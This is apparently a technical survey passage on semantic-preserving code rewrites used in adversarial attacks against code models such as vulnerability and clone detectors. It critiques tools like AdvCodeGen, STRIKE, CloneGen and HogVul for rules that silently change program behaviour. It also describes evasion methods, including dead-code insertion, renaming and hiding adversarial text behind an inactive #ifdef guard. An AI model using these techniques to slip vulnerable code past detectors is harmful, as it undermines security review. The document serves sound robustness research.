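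In C, the corresponding mistake is to insert `int size = p->size;` before the line `if (p == NULL) return 0;`. Dereferencing a null pointer is undefined behaviour, so an optimising compiler may treat `p` as non-null and delete the test. The inserted line adds a bug to a function that handled null pointers correctly, so a vulnerability detector that changes its answer from "safe" to "vulnerable" is right.

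Executing a declaration can have side effects even if the program never uses the variable. In C++, for example, `std::ofstream out("data.txt");` opens the file for writing and erases its contents.

Hort and colleagues mention duplicated assignments as another example of useless code. Repeating `x = 5;` is harmless if `x` is an ordinary variable, but repeating `x = x + 1;` adds 1 twice, and a second `line = reader.readLine();` skips a line of input.

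### Print statements and other effects judged unimportant

Hort and colleagues cite five papers for the rewrite that adds a print statement. In one of them, by Ramakrishnan and colleagues, the print statement is reachable. Their Java template is an unguarded `System.out.println` containing a string that the attack chooses. They add it either at the beginning of the method, where it runs on every call, or at the end. Their separate template for dead code, `if (false) { int <HOLE> = 0; }`, has a guard, and the attack replaces `<HOLE>` with a name.

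The more damaging template depended on the model. When the attack optimised the inserted text, the guarded declaration lowered code2seq's F1 score on a Java dataset by 2.9 points, while the print statement lowered it by the 10.2 points mentioned earlier. For seq2seq, which reads a program as a sequence of word fragments, the declaration lowered the score by 7.7 points and the print statement by 6.1. Ramakrishnan and colleagues could have put the print statement under `if (false)` too, which would have given the model the same string without changing the program's output.

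Log messages matter when a program's output is its result. One of the benchmarks in *Code Difference Guided Adversarial Example Generation for Deep Code Models* (Tian, Chen and Jin, 2023) consists of entries to the Google Code Jam programming competition, where an extra line of output can make a correct solution wrong.

Some definitions are loose enough to allow inserted code that slightly changes a program's output. *Security of Language Models for Code* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2024) defines an adversarial perturbation as a minor modification, such as dead-code insertion, that misleads a model "without significantly altering the data's meaning". Code that prints an extra log message might well meet this definition, because whoever runs the experiment decides what counts as significant. Comparing the outputs of the original and modified programs would give everyone the same answer.

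### Fixed templates

The oldest source of inserted code is a short list of fixed patterns. CARROT, an attack from 2022, uses hand-written patterns such as `while(false)` and `if(false)`, according to *Adversarial Attacks on Code Models with Discriminative Graph Patterns* (2023). Researchers need to work out when a fixed pattern is safe only once per language, but the result does not carry over to other languages. CARROT originally handled only C and C++, and Tian and colleagues extended it to Java and Python for their comparison. Any Java version has to drop `while(false)` because the compiler would reject every program that contains it.

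Templates also leave the choice of name open. The only restriction that Ramakrishnan and colleagues state is that different holes in a program must receive different names. In their Java template, the new variable's scope ends at the closing brace, so it doesn't affect later code, but the method won't compile if the name already belongs to a parameter or local variable in scope. They also attacked models of Python, which has no block scope. A Python version of the template has to assign to the name, and if that name belongs to a global that the function reads, the result is the `UnboundLocalError` described above. Requiring a name that occurs nowhere in the function would prevent both failures.

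Obvious templates such as `while(false)` also look unnatural, because developers have no good reason to write them. Tian and colleagues asked four programmers to rate how natural rewritten programs looked on a five-point scale. CARROT's programs averaged 2.94, while those from ALERT and from CODA, Tian and colleagues' own attack, averaged about 4.50. The need to look natural has pushed later attacks towards code that a developer might have written. Such code is riskier because it usually runs, so it has to meet the stricter condition.

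### Code taken from other programs

Another way to get natural-looking text is to copy it from a real program. The copied snippet may use variables that the new program does not declare, or redeclare ones that it already has. If the snippet runs, a `return` or `break` inside it can exit the surrounding function or loop. A guard that keeps the snippet from running prevents this, but a C or Java compiler still checks its names and types, and a copied `yield` still turns a Python function into a generator. Storing the snippet as text in an unused string variable avoids most of these problems, as long as the attack escapes the quotation marks and gives the variable a new name.

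According to Tian and colleagues, who developed CODA, the tool finds the class that the model ranks second for the program under attack and selects training programs that the model assigns to that class. It takes identifier names from these programs and counts how often they use certain structures, such as `while` loops compared with `for` loops. It then applies its own 20 rules to make the target program more like them, without copying any of their statements. Duan and colleagues instead describe CODA as inserting code blocks from programs with a different label.

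The CODA rule closest to insertion replaces a constant with a new variable holding the same value. The expression `hours * 60` might become `hours * k`, with `int k = 60;` added above it. The new variable is used, so this is not dead code in any of the three senses. Tian and colleagues require its name to differ from those of all existing variables, because a repeated name could cause errors or change the program's behaviour. This prevents collisions and captures among variables, but the new code may still fail to compile. For example, `byte b = 10;` compiles in Java but `int k = 10; byte b = k;` does not, because Java automatically converts an `int` to the smaller type only when its value is a compile-time constant.

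### Text from a language model

STRIKE, an attack by Duan and colleagues, uses a language model, by default OpenChat-3.5, to write its insertions. It splits the program into small blocks and sends the model one block at a time, with instructions to add one to four lines that look like a developer's temporary checks. The new lines must not perform input or output, call external methods, modify existing variables, change the control flow, throw exceptions or alter return values. The model returns ten versions of each block. STRIKE discards any that do not parse and keeps the five most similar to the original.

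These insertions contribute a good deal to the attack. Without them, the average ASR against CodeBERT across three tasks falls from 76.95% to 67.04%.

The instructions cover nearly all of the condition for reachable code, but a language model may not follow them. Duan and colleagues therefore check each final program before counting it as a success. For inserted code, the original statements must be unchanged, and the new ones must not assign to existing identifiers, call functions or contain control-transfer statements. The rule is sensible, and a tool can apply it using only the syntax tree. The table shows the rule applied literally to some Java insertions, with `return`, `break`, `continue` and `throw` counted as control transfers.

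| Inserted code | Allowed by the rule | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| `count = 0;` | no | overwrites a value that the program needs |
| `save(count);` | no | anything that `save` does |
| `if (count > 9) return 0;` | no | ends the method early |
| `int avg = total / count;` | yes | throws an exception if `count` is 0 |
| `int first = a[0];` | yes | throws an exception if `a` is null or empty |
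| `String s = "item " + item;` | yes | runs the `toString` method of `item` |
| `int[] t = a; t[0] = 0;` | yes | overwrites the first element of `a` |
| `while (n > 0) { int t = n; }` | yes | never ends if `n` is positive |

The rule is worth having because the first three rows are the mistakes that an insertion tool is most likely to make. Of the rest, the division and the array access are the most worrying, because they are the kind of read-only inspection that the instructions encourage. Duan and colleagues tell the model not to throw exceptions, but their static check for insertions does not test for this. The string example contains a call that does not appear in the syntax tree, because Java converts the object to text automatically. In the array example, `t` is a new name for an existing array, so the assignment does not mention any existing identifier.

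Inserted declarations can also clash with existing names, because the model is given only the block it is changing, not the variables declared in the rest of the function. If it adds `int last = a[i];` inside a loop and the function already has a variable called `last`, the program won't compile in Java. It may compile in C, but the new variable then captures any later use of `last` in the same loop body. Duan and colleagues describe a check for collisions and capture when they rename identifiers, but not when they insert declarations.

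A stricter rule for Java could allow only declarations of new variables whose names occur nowhere in the method. The initial value would have to be a constant or a comparison between local variables of primitive types, as in `boolean big = n > 100;`. Such a comparison cannot throw an exception or call a method, and the compiler rejects it if `n` has no value yet. The tool would also have to insert the line inside an existing pair of braces, so that it does not become the body of an `if` written without braces. Integer addition would also be safe in Java, because it wraps around when it overflows. In C, `int next = n + 1;` is undefined behaviour when `n` is the largest possible integer, even if the program never uses `next`.

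## Rewriting loops, branches, expressions and types

Unlike renaming and insertion, a third family of rewrites replaces the structure of the original statements, for example by turning a `for` loop into a `while` loop or an `if` into a `switch`. Papers usually present these rewrites as a table of rules, with a line of code before and after each change. Each rule preserves the program's semantics only under certain conditions, and papers seldom list these conditions in the tables.

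*AdvCodeGen* (Jung, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a useful example because its table of rules is unusually broad, with 19 for C and C++. Jung and colleagues use these rules to attack six fine-tuned vulnerability detectors, from CodeT5 with 60 million parameters to StarCoder2 with 3 billion. Their tool parses a function, finds the places where a rule fits and picks a rule at random. GPT-4o-mini then makes the change, prompted to keep all unit tests passing. The only check during generation is that Tree-sitter can parse the result.

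The counterexamples below apply the printed rows literally, which is a little unfair because the rows are abbreviated and GPT-4o-mini may well have handled many of these cases correctly. But some rewritten programs did fail their unit tests when Jung and colleagues tried the rules on a separate benchmark. They also implemented the same 19 rules without a language model, to compare how varied the output was. Someone has to write down the conditions for each rule in a conventional tool like this, because it can't judge when a rule applies.

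### Branches

The if-to-switch rule replaces

```c
if (C1) A1; else A2;
```

with

```c
switch (C1) { case 1: A1; break; default: A2; }
```

In C, an `if` takes its first branch for any nonzero value, but `case 1` matches only 1. If the condition is `flags & 4` and that bit is set, it evaluates to 4, so the original runs `A1` and the new version runs `A2`. The rule is safe for a comparison such as `a > b`, which always gives 0 or 1. Writing `switch ((C1) != 0)` would make it safe for other integers and for pointers, which C doesn't allow as the value of a `switch`.

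The switch-to-if rule is the same row applied in reverse and has the same fault. If `C1` is 2, the `switch` runs its default branch `A2`, while `if (C1)` runs `A1`. The correct condition is `C1 == 1`.

Both rules also need to know whether a branch contains a `break`. This loop handles lines of text until it reaches an end marker:

```c
while (read_line(buf)) {
    if (is_end(buf)) break;
    else handle(buf);
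}
```

`break` exits only the closest enclosing loop or `switch` (Celeste, 2024, *Named loops, v3*). Once the `if` has become a `switch`, the `break` exits the `switch` and the loop continues past the end marker.

Another of the 19 rules adds an empty case to a `switch` to make it look more complicated, turning `switch (x) {case 1: foo();}` into `switch (x) {case 0:; case 1: foo();}`. According to *switch Statement* in GNU's C manual, a `switch` without a default does nothing when no case matches, and a case without a `break` continues into the next one. When `x` is 0, the original therefore does nothing, but the new version calls `foo`. Writing `case 0: break;` fixes this example but would be wrong in a `switch` with a default branch, because 0 used to go there. If the `switch` already has a `case 0`, adding another stops the code from compiling.

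Fall-through also matters when a rule converts `switch` to `if`. *Challenging Machine Learning-based Clone Detectors via Semantic-preserving Code Transformations* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2021) presents CloneGen, a tool that applies 15 rules to C programs to fool clone detectors. Its switch rule turns `case 60: BodyA case 70: BodyB default: BodyC` into a chain of `if` and `else if`. As the rule is written, the value 60 runs all three bodies before the change and only `BodyA` afterwards. If the bodies are meant to end in `break`, the rule has to remove those statements, because a `break` in the new chain either fails to compile or exits a surrounding loop.

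### Loops and jumps

Converting a `for` loop to a `while` loop is probably the most familiar rule of this kind. The row in AdvCodeGen's table moves the increment to the end of the body, so that `for (i=0; i<n; i++) foo();` becomes `i=0; while(i<n) { foo(); i++; }`. Now consider a loop that adds up the non-negative elements of an array:

```c
for (i = 0; i < n; i++) {
    if (a[i] < 0) continue;
    sum += a[i];
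}
```

In a `for` loop, `continue` jumps to the increment, but rewriting the loop as a `while` loop moves the increment into the body, where `continue` jumps over it. A loop that uses `continue` to skip negative elements then never gets past the first one. If the `for` header declares `i`, moving the declaration out of the loop also widens the scope of `i`, which can cause separate errors.

The reverse rule fails on the same keyword. This loop sends `n` messages and retries each one until it succeeds:

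```c
i = 0;
while (i < n) {
    if (!send(i)) continue;
    i++;
}
```

Moving `i++` from the body of a `while` loop into a `for` header makes `continue` run the increment, so the program no longer retries a message after a failure. CloneGen avoids this by turning `while (c)` into `for (; c;)` and leaving the body unchanged, which is safe whether or not the body contains `continue`.

Two of Jung and colleagues' rules add a level of nesting to a loop. Wrapping `while (c) { foo(); }` in `while (1) { ... break; }` is safe, because the inner loop does exactly what the original did and the outer loop then stops. The rule for `for` loops prints `for (...)` twice, with an ellipsis for both headers. If the outer loop gets a copy of the original header, the program evaluates parts of that header twice. Take `for (; n--;)` with `n` equal to 3:

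| Step | Value tested | `n` afterwards | Body runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outer test | 3 | 2 | no |
| First inner test | 2 | 1 | yes |
| Second inner test | 1 | 0 | yes |
| Third inner test | 0 | −1 | no |

The body runs twice instead of three times. The usual header `i=0; i<n; i++` can be duplicated safely because the inner loop resets `i` to 0 and the comparison has no side effects. An outer `for (;;)` would be safe with any header, and the ellipsis may have led GPT-4o-mini to write one.

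CloneGen also converts `do` loops, which run their body once before testing the condition, into `while` loops with a copy of the body in front. As Zhang and colleagues note, the body still runs once before the first test, but that first copy is now outside the loop. C programmers often write `do { ... } while (0)` so that they can leave a block early with `break`. After the rewrite, the `break` in the first copy has no loop to leave, so the code doesn't compile. If another loop surrounds the code, it does compile, but the `break` leaves that loop instead.

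Removing a `goto` is harder than its row suggests. The rule replaces a jump to `L1: return x;` with a direct `return x;`. C programs often use such jumps to reach cleanup code:

```c
    if (n > 64) goto out;
    copy(buf, src, n);
out:
    free(buf);
    return n;
```

Copying only the `return` leaks the buffer when `n` exceeds 64. The tool has to copy everything that follows the label, and keep the original code for the path that reaches the label without a jump. Dropping the call to `free` could also repair a function whose only fault was freeing the same buffer twice. This rule, applied alone to functions from the BigVul dataset, had an ASR of 100% against CodeT5, CodeBERT and UniXcoder. BigVul has no unit tests, so this figure is a raw ASR and doesn't show how many functions kept their cleanup code.

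### Expressions and types

Jung and colleagues' scaling rule looks harmless in ordinary algebra. It multiplies both sides of a comparison by 2 and then by one half, changing `x + y > z` to

```c
(x * 2.0 * 0.5) + y > z * 2.0 * 0.5
```

The constants `2.0` and `0.5` are doubles, so C converts integer operands to doubles. A double has 53 bits of precision. If `x` and `z` are 64-bit integers equal to 2⁵³ and `y` is 1, the original comparison is true, but the new one is false because 2⁵³ + 1 rounds to 2⁵³.

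Numbers that large are rare in most programs, but the rule can also change much more typical code. Suppose a function uses 32-bit unsigned integers for a bounds check:

```c
if (off + len > size) return -1;
```

With `off` equal to 4,294,967,295 and `len` equal to 2, the sum wraps around to 1. The check then passes for any `size` of at least 1, and the function may read outside its buffer. After the rewrite, the program computes the sum as a double, gets 4,294,967,297 and rejects the request. The rewrite fixes an integer-overflow vulnerability, much as the added length check did for `greet`.

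Most of the remaining type errors come from a conversion that the short example leaves out:

| AdvCodeGen rule | Rewritten code | A case where the result changes |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary variable | `return x + y;` becomes `int tmp = x + y; return tmp;` | `x` and `y` are the doubles 0.25 and 0.5, so the function returns 0 instead of 0.75 |
| Ternary to if | `v = cond ? a : b;` becomes an `if` with two assignments | `cond` is true, `a` is the `int` −1, `b` is an `unsigned int` and `v` has 64 bits, so `v` becomes −1 instead of 4,294,967,295 |
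| Type normalisation | `char x` becomes `int8_t x` | plain `char` is unsigned and the program stores 200, which becomes −56 |

The ternary case is easy to miss. C converts the result of `cond ? a : b` to a common type of `a` and `b`, here `unsigned int`, while two separate assignments each keep their own type. The last case depends on the machine because C lets each compiler decide whether plain `char` is signed. It is usually signed on x86 and unsigned on ARM Linux, so a test on a typical desktop computer would not find the error.

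Jung and colleagues examined their failed rewrites by hand and report that type normalisation and renaming sometimes changed a program's meaning. Type normalisation was also one of the more effective rules. Used alone on BigVul, it had an attack success rate of 75.44% against CodeT5 and 90.74% against StarCoder2. With rates this high, it is worth finding out how many of the successes came from invalid rewrites, since the figures don't show whether any did.

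Even replacing a constant can stop a program from compiling. In an example of CloneGen's output, `10` in the initialiser of an integer array becomes `(5+2.5+2.5)`. The value is still 10 but is now floating-point, and C converts it to an integer. C++ has rejected such conversions inside braces since 2011, so the line compiles as C but not as modern C++.

### Changing the order

Reordering is safe when neither part affects the other. For two neighbouring statements A and B, let R be the set of locations a statement reads and W the set it writes. Swapping them requires that

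W(A) ∩ R(B) = ∅, R(A) ∩ W(B) = ∅ and W(A) ∩ W(B) = ∅.

These conditions rule out data dependence. CloneGen's statement-swapping rule requires this and also the absence of control dependence, meaning that neither statement determines whether the other runs. Its example swaps `a=b+10;` and `c=d+10;`, which meet both requirements if the four names are ordinary integer variables.

Zhang and colleagues describe the necessary analysis as fast and easy, and CloneGen works only on the program's syntax. Comparing variable names is easy but not enough, because the sets contain memory locations. In C, `*p = 1;` and `y = x;` share no names, yet they conflict if `p` points to `x`. The sets also have to include the state of files and streams. For example, `scanf("%d", &n);` and `scanf("%d", &m);` write to different variables but read from the same stream, so swapping them gives `n` the value meant for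 `m`.

Exceptions add another condition. Suppose `ready` is a field of a Java object:

```java
ready = false;
int share = total / count;
```

The statements share no data, but swapping them can still change the program's behavior. If `count` is 0, the division throws an exception. In the original order, a caller that catches it finds `ready` set to `false`. After a swap, the division throws before the assignment runs, so `ready` keeps its old value. A sound rule can avoid this by swapping only statements that always finish normally.

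The same questions arise within a single expression. One of the AdvCodeGen rules changes `x + y * z` to `z * y + x`. For integer variables this is safe, because the program adds and multiplies the same pairs of numbers. Now let `x` and `z` both be calls to a function `next()` that returns 1 the first time and 2 the second, and let `y` be 10:

```java
next() + 10 * next()    // 1 + 20 = 21
next() * 10 + next()    // 10 + 2 = 12
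```

Java evaluates operands from left to right, so the result changes from 21 to 12. But in C, according to GNU's *Reordering of Operands*, a program may call either function first in `foo () + bar ()`. Both versions can therefore give 21 or 12, and the swap adds no result that C did not already allow. A particular compiler may still produce 21 for one version and 12 for the other, so researchers who compare outputs should treat the swap as unsafe.

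*NATGVD* (Rath, Qi and colleagues, 2025) attacks vulnerability detectors that represent code as a graph. One of its rules swaps the elements of a condition, but only if the condition contains no expressions with side effects, such as assignments or function calls. The rule does not apply to `f() < x`, for instance, because `f` might change `x`.

That requirement is enough for the comparisons given as examples, but would not be for conditions joined by `&&`. C evaluates the right side of `p != NULL && p->len > 0` only if the left side is true. The condition contains no assignment or call, but after a swap the program reads `p->len` before testing `p`. The same thing can happen when a rule moves part of a condition into a temporary variable, as AdvCodeGen's decomposition rule does. Moving `total / n` out of `n != 0 && total / n > t` makes the program divide by `n` before checking that it isn't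 zero.

### Preconditions and refusals

To be sound, these rules need preconditions, as renaming does. For converting a `for` loop to a `while` loop, the check could work like this:

1. Find every `continue` in the loop body.
2. Ignore those that belong to a loop nested inside the body. A `continue` inside a nested `switch` still counts, because it acts on the loop.
3. If none remain, convert the loop. If any remain, copy the increment in front of each one or refuse.
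4. If the body contains something the tool can't resolve, such as an unknown macro that might hide a `continue`, refuse.

The last step treats an inconclusive result as a "no", as Leroy's validators do. For `continue`, the analysis is a short traversal of the syntax tree, but it is much harder for pointers and function calls.

NATGVD follows this general design. Clang, a C and C++ compiler, must first be able to parse the function. The tool then looks for candidate places and tests the rule's constraints at each one. When it splits a long assignment into steps, it also determines the type of each temporary variable, which AdvCodeGen's rows do not specify. Rath and colleagues excluded rewrites of return values because functions in these datasets usually come without the code needed to determine their types. The tool could parse 81.14% to 85.01% of the vulnerable functions that the target detectors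 had correctly identified, and could rewrite 30.8% to 62.82% of them. Refusals account for only part of that gap, since many functions contain nothing that fits a rule.

The design can still fail if its list of constraints is incomplete. Rath and colleagues argue that altering conditional statements, including loops, preserves behaviour as long as side effects within expressions stay in the same order. The loop with `continue` is a counterexample. They state no condition on `continue` for converting `for` loops, although their tool may have one. They did compile every file they generated from the Devign dataset, and they inspected 100 files by hand.

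Other papers assert that their transformations preserve semantics without proving it. Zhang and colleagues write that all of CloneGen's operators "guarantee to have the same semantics". They support this with formal rules labelled operational semantics, which is a standard method for defining what a program does. But the arrows in those rules stand for changes to the program's text rather than steps in its execution. The rule for `for` loops restates the rewrite in symbols, with no condition on `continue`, and doesn't prove that the original and rewritten loops behave alike.

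*HogVul* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026), an attack on vulnerability detectors, contains six of CloneGen's control-flow rules almost unchanged. Its table again gives a `for` rule without a condition on `continue` and a `switch` rule without `break`. The paper defines a successful attack as one that keeps the program's functionality, but its procedure for restructuring code chooses a kind of structure and a position, applies the change and returns the result without testing whether the functionality is preserved. HogVul reached an ASR of 97.28% against a CodeT5 model fine-tuned on Devign.

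Some rules need no analysis because their replacement is correct everywhere. For example, one rule turns `while (c)` into `for (; c;)`, and HogVul's printed example changes `while (1)` to `for (;;)`. NATGVD wraps the whole condition in `!(...)` and swaps the two branches. This works even for floating-point numbers. Replacing `a < b` with `a >= b` instead would not, because both comparisons are false if either value is NaN, the special value for an undefined result such as 0.0/0.0.

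## Macros, headers and scope in C and C++

The conditions so far assume that a source file contains the program that the compiler translates. In C and C++ this is only partly true. Before it parses anything, the GNU compiler GCC replaces some of the text and inserts other files, as the Free Software Foundation's *Preprocessing* (2022) explains. The preprocessor does this work, and programmers control it with lines that start with `#`:

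- `#include "list.h"` inserts the contents of the file `list.h`.
- `#define LIMIT 64` creates a macro, a name that the preprocessor replaces with other text in the code that follows. Macros can also take arguments.
- `#ifdef FAST` keeps the next lines, up to an `#else` or `#endif`, only if a macro called `FAST` exists.

In *An empirical analysis of C preprocessor use*, Ernst, Badros and Notkin (2002) studied 1.4 million lines of C from 26 packages and found that programmers use preprocessor features heavily.

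Macro replacement ignores the grammar of C. Garrido (2005), in *Program Refactoring in the Presence of Preprocessor Directives*, gives this example:

```c
#define SQUARE(A)   A * A
```

`SQUARE(10)` is 100. If a rewrite replaces the constant `10` with `5 + 5`, the preprocessor produces `5 + 5 * 5 + 5`, which is 35.

A tool that parses the file without preprocessing it will take `SQUARE(10)` for a function call. The same mistake matters more in this case:

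```c
#define MAX(a, b) ((a) > (b) ? (a) : (b))

int best = MAX(next(), 10);
```

The macro copies its first argument into two places. If `next()` returns 12 the first time and 20 the second, `best` is 20. Moving `next()` into a temporary variable would be harmless if `MAX` were a function, but with the macro it makes `next()` run only once, so `best` is 12.

Macros can also hide control flow. The Lua interpreter's source defines `vmcase(l)` as `case l:`, so a tool that converts `switch` to `if` without expanding macros will find no cases in a `switch` that uses `vmcase`.

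### Names that a macro adds, prints or builds

This function returns the smaller of two numbers, using a macro that swaps them if they are in the wrong order:

```c
#define SWAP(a, b) { int tmp = a; a = b; b = tmp; }

int smaller(int x, int y) {
    if (x > y) SWAP(x, y)
    return x;
}
```

`smaller(5, 3)` returns 3. Now rename `y` to `tmp`. The macro call becomes `SWAP(x, tmp)`, which expands to

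```c
{ int tmp = x; x = tmp; tmp = tmp; }
```

Inside the braces, every use of the renamed parameter now refers to the macro's own `tmp`. The code compiles, but nothing gets swapped, so `smaller(5, 3)` returns 5. ALERT's rule that a new name must not occur in the code does not prevent this if the attack has only the function, because `tmp` occurs only in the macro. Attacks that look for natural names are more likely to cause this error than attacks that use random strings, because macro authors also use natural names like `tmp`.

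A macro can also use a variable that belongs to its caller. In one of Garrido's examples, the macro `ER1` stands for `errstatus = 1`, and two functions that call it each have a local variable `errstatus`. Renaming the variable in one function but not in the macro leaves `ER1` without a variable to assign to, so that function doesn't compile. If the program also has a global `errstatus`, the function compiles, but `ER1` sets the global instead. Changing the macro as well breaks the other function. The same macro can also set a structure field, as in `buff.ER1`.

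The operator `#` turns a macro argument into a string:

```c
#define SHOW(v) printf(#v " = %d\n", v)
```

If `count` is 3, `SHOW(count)` prints `count = 3`. Renaming the variable to `total` changes the output to `total = 3`. Garrido found no case in which `#` made a refactoring incorrect, but this is one if printed output counts as behaviour. Similarly, when `assert(count > 0)` fails, the standard macro `assert` prints the text of the condition and the line number, so even inserting a line above it changes the message. Duan and colleagues' rule for vulnerable programs allows such differences because it compares only the category of failure. They matter more when the program uses the string, for example when a macro registers each function under its own name as a command that users can type.

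Another operator, `##`, joins two pieces of text into a single name:

```c
#define FIELD(n) field_##n

int total(void) {
    int field_a = 3, field_b = 4;
    return FIELD(a) + FIELD(b);
}
```

`FIELD(a)` expands to `field_a`, but a search for `field_a` finds only the declaration. If a tool renames that declaration to `width`, the function no longer compiles. If the function also had a variable called `a`, a tool renaming that variable might wrongly rename the `a` in `FIELD(a)` too, which would select a different field.

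Macro expansion can create new macro calls even without `##`. According to *Macro pitfalls*, a chapter in a preprocessor manual, the preprocessor checks the result of each replacement for more macro calls. If `call_with_1(x)` is defined as `x(1)` and `twice(x)` as `(2*(x))`, then `call_with_1(twice)` becomes `twice(1)` and then `(2*(1))`, so a tool that searches the original file for calls to `twice` misses this call.

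### Code that the current build leaves out

Conditional compilation lets one file describe several programs, called variants. Liebig, Janker and colleagues (2015), in *Morpheus*, tested the Xcode development environment on a file like this one:

```c
#ifdef A
int global = 1;
#else
int global = 0;
#endif

int foo() {
    int local = global;
    return local;
}
```

Xcode renamed `global` to `activated` in the second declaration and in `foo`, but not in the first declaration. The program still compiles without `A`, but with `A` it fails because `activated` is not declared. A compile check with the default settings would not reveal the error.

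They also found a silent failure in Eclipse. A program printed "Enter debug." and "Leave debug.", and only variant `A` printed a third message between them. When they asked Eclipse to move these statements into a new function, it moved the first and last but left the conditional one behind. Variant `A` still compiled but printed its messages in a different order.

Compiling every variant is rarely possible. The Linux kernel has more than 10,000 configuration options, according to Liebig, Apel and colleagues, in *Handling Static Configurability in Refactoring Engines*. Parsing the whole file with all its branches doesn't solve the problem either, because a directive can split a statement:

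```c
#ifdef FAST
    if (n > 8) {
#else
    if (n > 0) {
#endif
        run(n);
    }
```

Each variant has one opening brace and one closing brace, but the file has two opening braces and only one closing brace.

Some attacks use conditional compilation to hide inserted text. *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors* describes one that puts adversarial text behind `#ifdef DEBUG_MODE`. The guard is inactive under the study's compilation settings, so the text has no effect. In a project that defines `DEBUG_MODE` for its debug builds, the compiler would try to parse the text. The study does not claim that any of its rewrites are equivalent at run time.

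### Functions without their headers

A tool can avoid most of these failures if it has the macro definitions. Benchmarks of single functions usually omit them, along with the headers that declare types and other functions. This can leave out a lot of code. When Garrido loaded one source file from the Linux kernel, `init/main.c`, it brought in 227 header files, and the 228 files together defined 6,653 macros.

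Without headers, even the grammar can be uncertain. The line

```c
item * next;
```

declares a pointer called `next` if `item` is a type. If `item` is a variable, the line multiplies two numbers and discards the result. A parser that has only the function must guess.

The tool must also make an assumption about what `SWAP(x, y)` does. If it treats the macro as a function, it will record that the call only reads `x` and `y`, because a C function can't change a caller's local integer without the variable's address. It may then move a statement that reads `x` across the call. The conditions for reordering statements are still correct, but the tool has applied them to the wrong read and write sets.

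A renamer also can't determine which names the headers already use. Even without headers, GCC's default mode on Linux defines `linux` as a macro for 1. If a variable is renamed to `linux`, the preprocessor turns `int linux = 0;` into `int 1 = 0;`, which does not compile. Macros with arguments cause less trouble, because the preprocessor expands them only where an opening parenthesis follows the name. A variable called `max` can therefore coexist with a macro `max(a, b)`.

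If renaming a local variable in C causes a clash with a header, and the function's own text does not reveal the clash, the result is usually a compilation error, as in the earlier `size_t` and `printf` examples. Macros such as `SWAP` are the main exception. Renaming functions is riskier. If a rewrite renames a program's own function to `read` in a file that does not include the header declaring the standard `read`, the program may compile and link, but other libraries in the same process may then call the program's function instead of the standard one.

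### Two faults in published rewriting tools

Hort and colleagues applied published rewriting tools to C functions from the Devign vulnerability dataset and rejected 23 of the 39 rewrites they examined. One fault came from RoPGen, a tool originally built to identify who wrote a piece of code. Its variable renaming did not account for the assembly code in some Devign functions.

Hort and colleagues do not print the function concerned, but a short example shows how such a renaming can fail:

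```c
unsigned reverse_bytes(unsigned v) {
    asm("bswap %0" : "+r"(v));
    return v;
}
```

The text in quotation marks is an x86 instruction that reverses the order of four bytes. The rest makes GCC run it on `v` and store the result there. If a tool renames `v` to `word` but skips the assembly statement, `"+r"(v)` stays unchanged and the code no longer compiles. If the file has a global variable `v`, the code may compile, but the instruction changes the global and the function returns its argument unchanged.

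The second fault came from a rewrite that moves variable declarations into control statements. Here is a reconstruction of the original code:

```c
int i;
for (i = 0; i < n; i++) sum += a[i];
for (i = 0; i < m; i++) sum += b[i];
```

The rewrite turns it into this:

```c
for (int i = 0; i < n; i++) sum += a[i];
for (i = 0; i < m; i++) sum += b[i];
```

The new `i` exists only inside the first loop, so the second loop uses an undeclared variable, which the compiler rejects unless an outer `i` is in scope. In that case, the second loop uses the outer `i` and may overwrite a value the program needs.

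The rewrite is safe only if every use of `i` lies inside the loop that receives the declaration and that loop sets `i` before reading it. Otherwise, `i` might need to keep its value between iterations of a surrounding loop, but the moved declaration would create a new variable each time.

Hort and colleagues also found that some rewrites could not be applied to isolated functions. Adding an import, for example, requires a whole file.

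### Renaming and retyping in C++

C++ allows overloading, where several functions share a name. The compiler chooses among them by their argument types, so changing a variable's type can change which function runs. With `char grade = 'A';`, the statement `std::cout << grade;` prints `A`. If a rewrite widens the type to `int`, the same statement prints `65`, because the compiler picks the version of `<<` for integers. Hort and colleagues list "Promote data types" among the published rewrites.

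Renaming can have the same effect through argument-dependent lookup, a rule under which the compiler also searches for a function in the namespaces of its arguments' types. A namespace is a named group of declarations, such as `geo` here:

```cpp
namespace geo {
    struct Point { int x, y; };
    int norm(const Point& p) { return p.x + p.y; }
}

template <class T>
int score(const T& p) { return p.x * p.x + p.y * p.y; }

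int test() {
    geo::Point p{3, 4};
    return score(p);
}
```

`score` is a template, a pattern from which the compiler generates a function for each type that needs one. `test()` returns 3² + 4² = 25. Now rename `score` to `norm`, both where it is declared and in the call. No other declaration outside `geo` has that name, so a simple collision check passes. The compiler then resolves `norm(p)` as follows:

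1. The ordinary search finds the renamed template.
2. Because `p` has a type from `geo`, the compiler also searches that namespace and finds `geo::norm`.
3. Both functions fit the argument equally well, and C++ prefers an ordinary function to a template.

The program compiles, but `test()` now returns 3 + 4 = 7. Writing `::norm(p)` would fix the call, because the compiler looks up a name that starts with `::` in the global scope and does not search `geo`.

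Inheritance creates a third problem. Suppose a class `Gauge` has a method `set(int)`, its subclass `Dial` has a method `turn(double)`, and a program calls `set(3)` on a `Dial`. If a rewrite renames `turn` to `set`, a C++ compiler finds `set` in `Dial` and stops looking, which hides the inherited method. The call then converts 3 to 3.0 and runs the renamed method. A Java compiler would consider both methods and still choose `set(int)`.

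Comparing bindings before and after the change would catch all three errors. But the tool would have to implement C++'s rules for overloads and templates, and have every relevant header, so in practice it needs a complete compiler front end.

### How refactoring tools handle macros

A tool could avoid handling macros and directives by running the preprocessor first and rewriting its output. The result would be correct for one variant, but Garrido points out that it may then be impossible to recover the original source. In an adversarial test, the model would also receive expanded code, which differs from what programmers write.

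Garrido's refactoring tool for C, CRefactory, expands macros internally but records where each token came from. It keeps the branches of conditional directives and, when a directive splits a statement, completes the statement in each branch so that it can parse them. It renames a variable in roughly four steps:

1. Check that the new name does not clash with another in the scope and that the file is writable. Directories of library headers count as read-only.
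2. Change each use of the variable. If the use came from an argument to a macro, change the argument. If it came from the macro's body, mark the macro for change.
3. If a macro built the name with `##`, undo everything.
4. If another call to a marked macro refers to a different variable or field, undo everything.

These steps handle `ER1` and `FIELD`, but they may not catch `SWAP`. Garrido's precondition, as printed, tests whether the new name is visible at the place the user selected, and the macro's `tmp` is not visible where `y` is declared.

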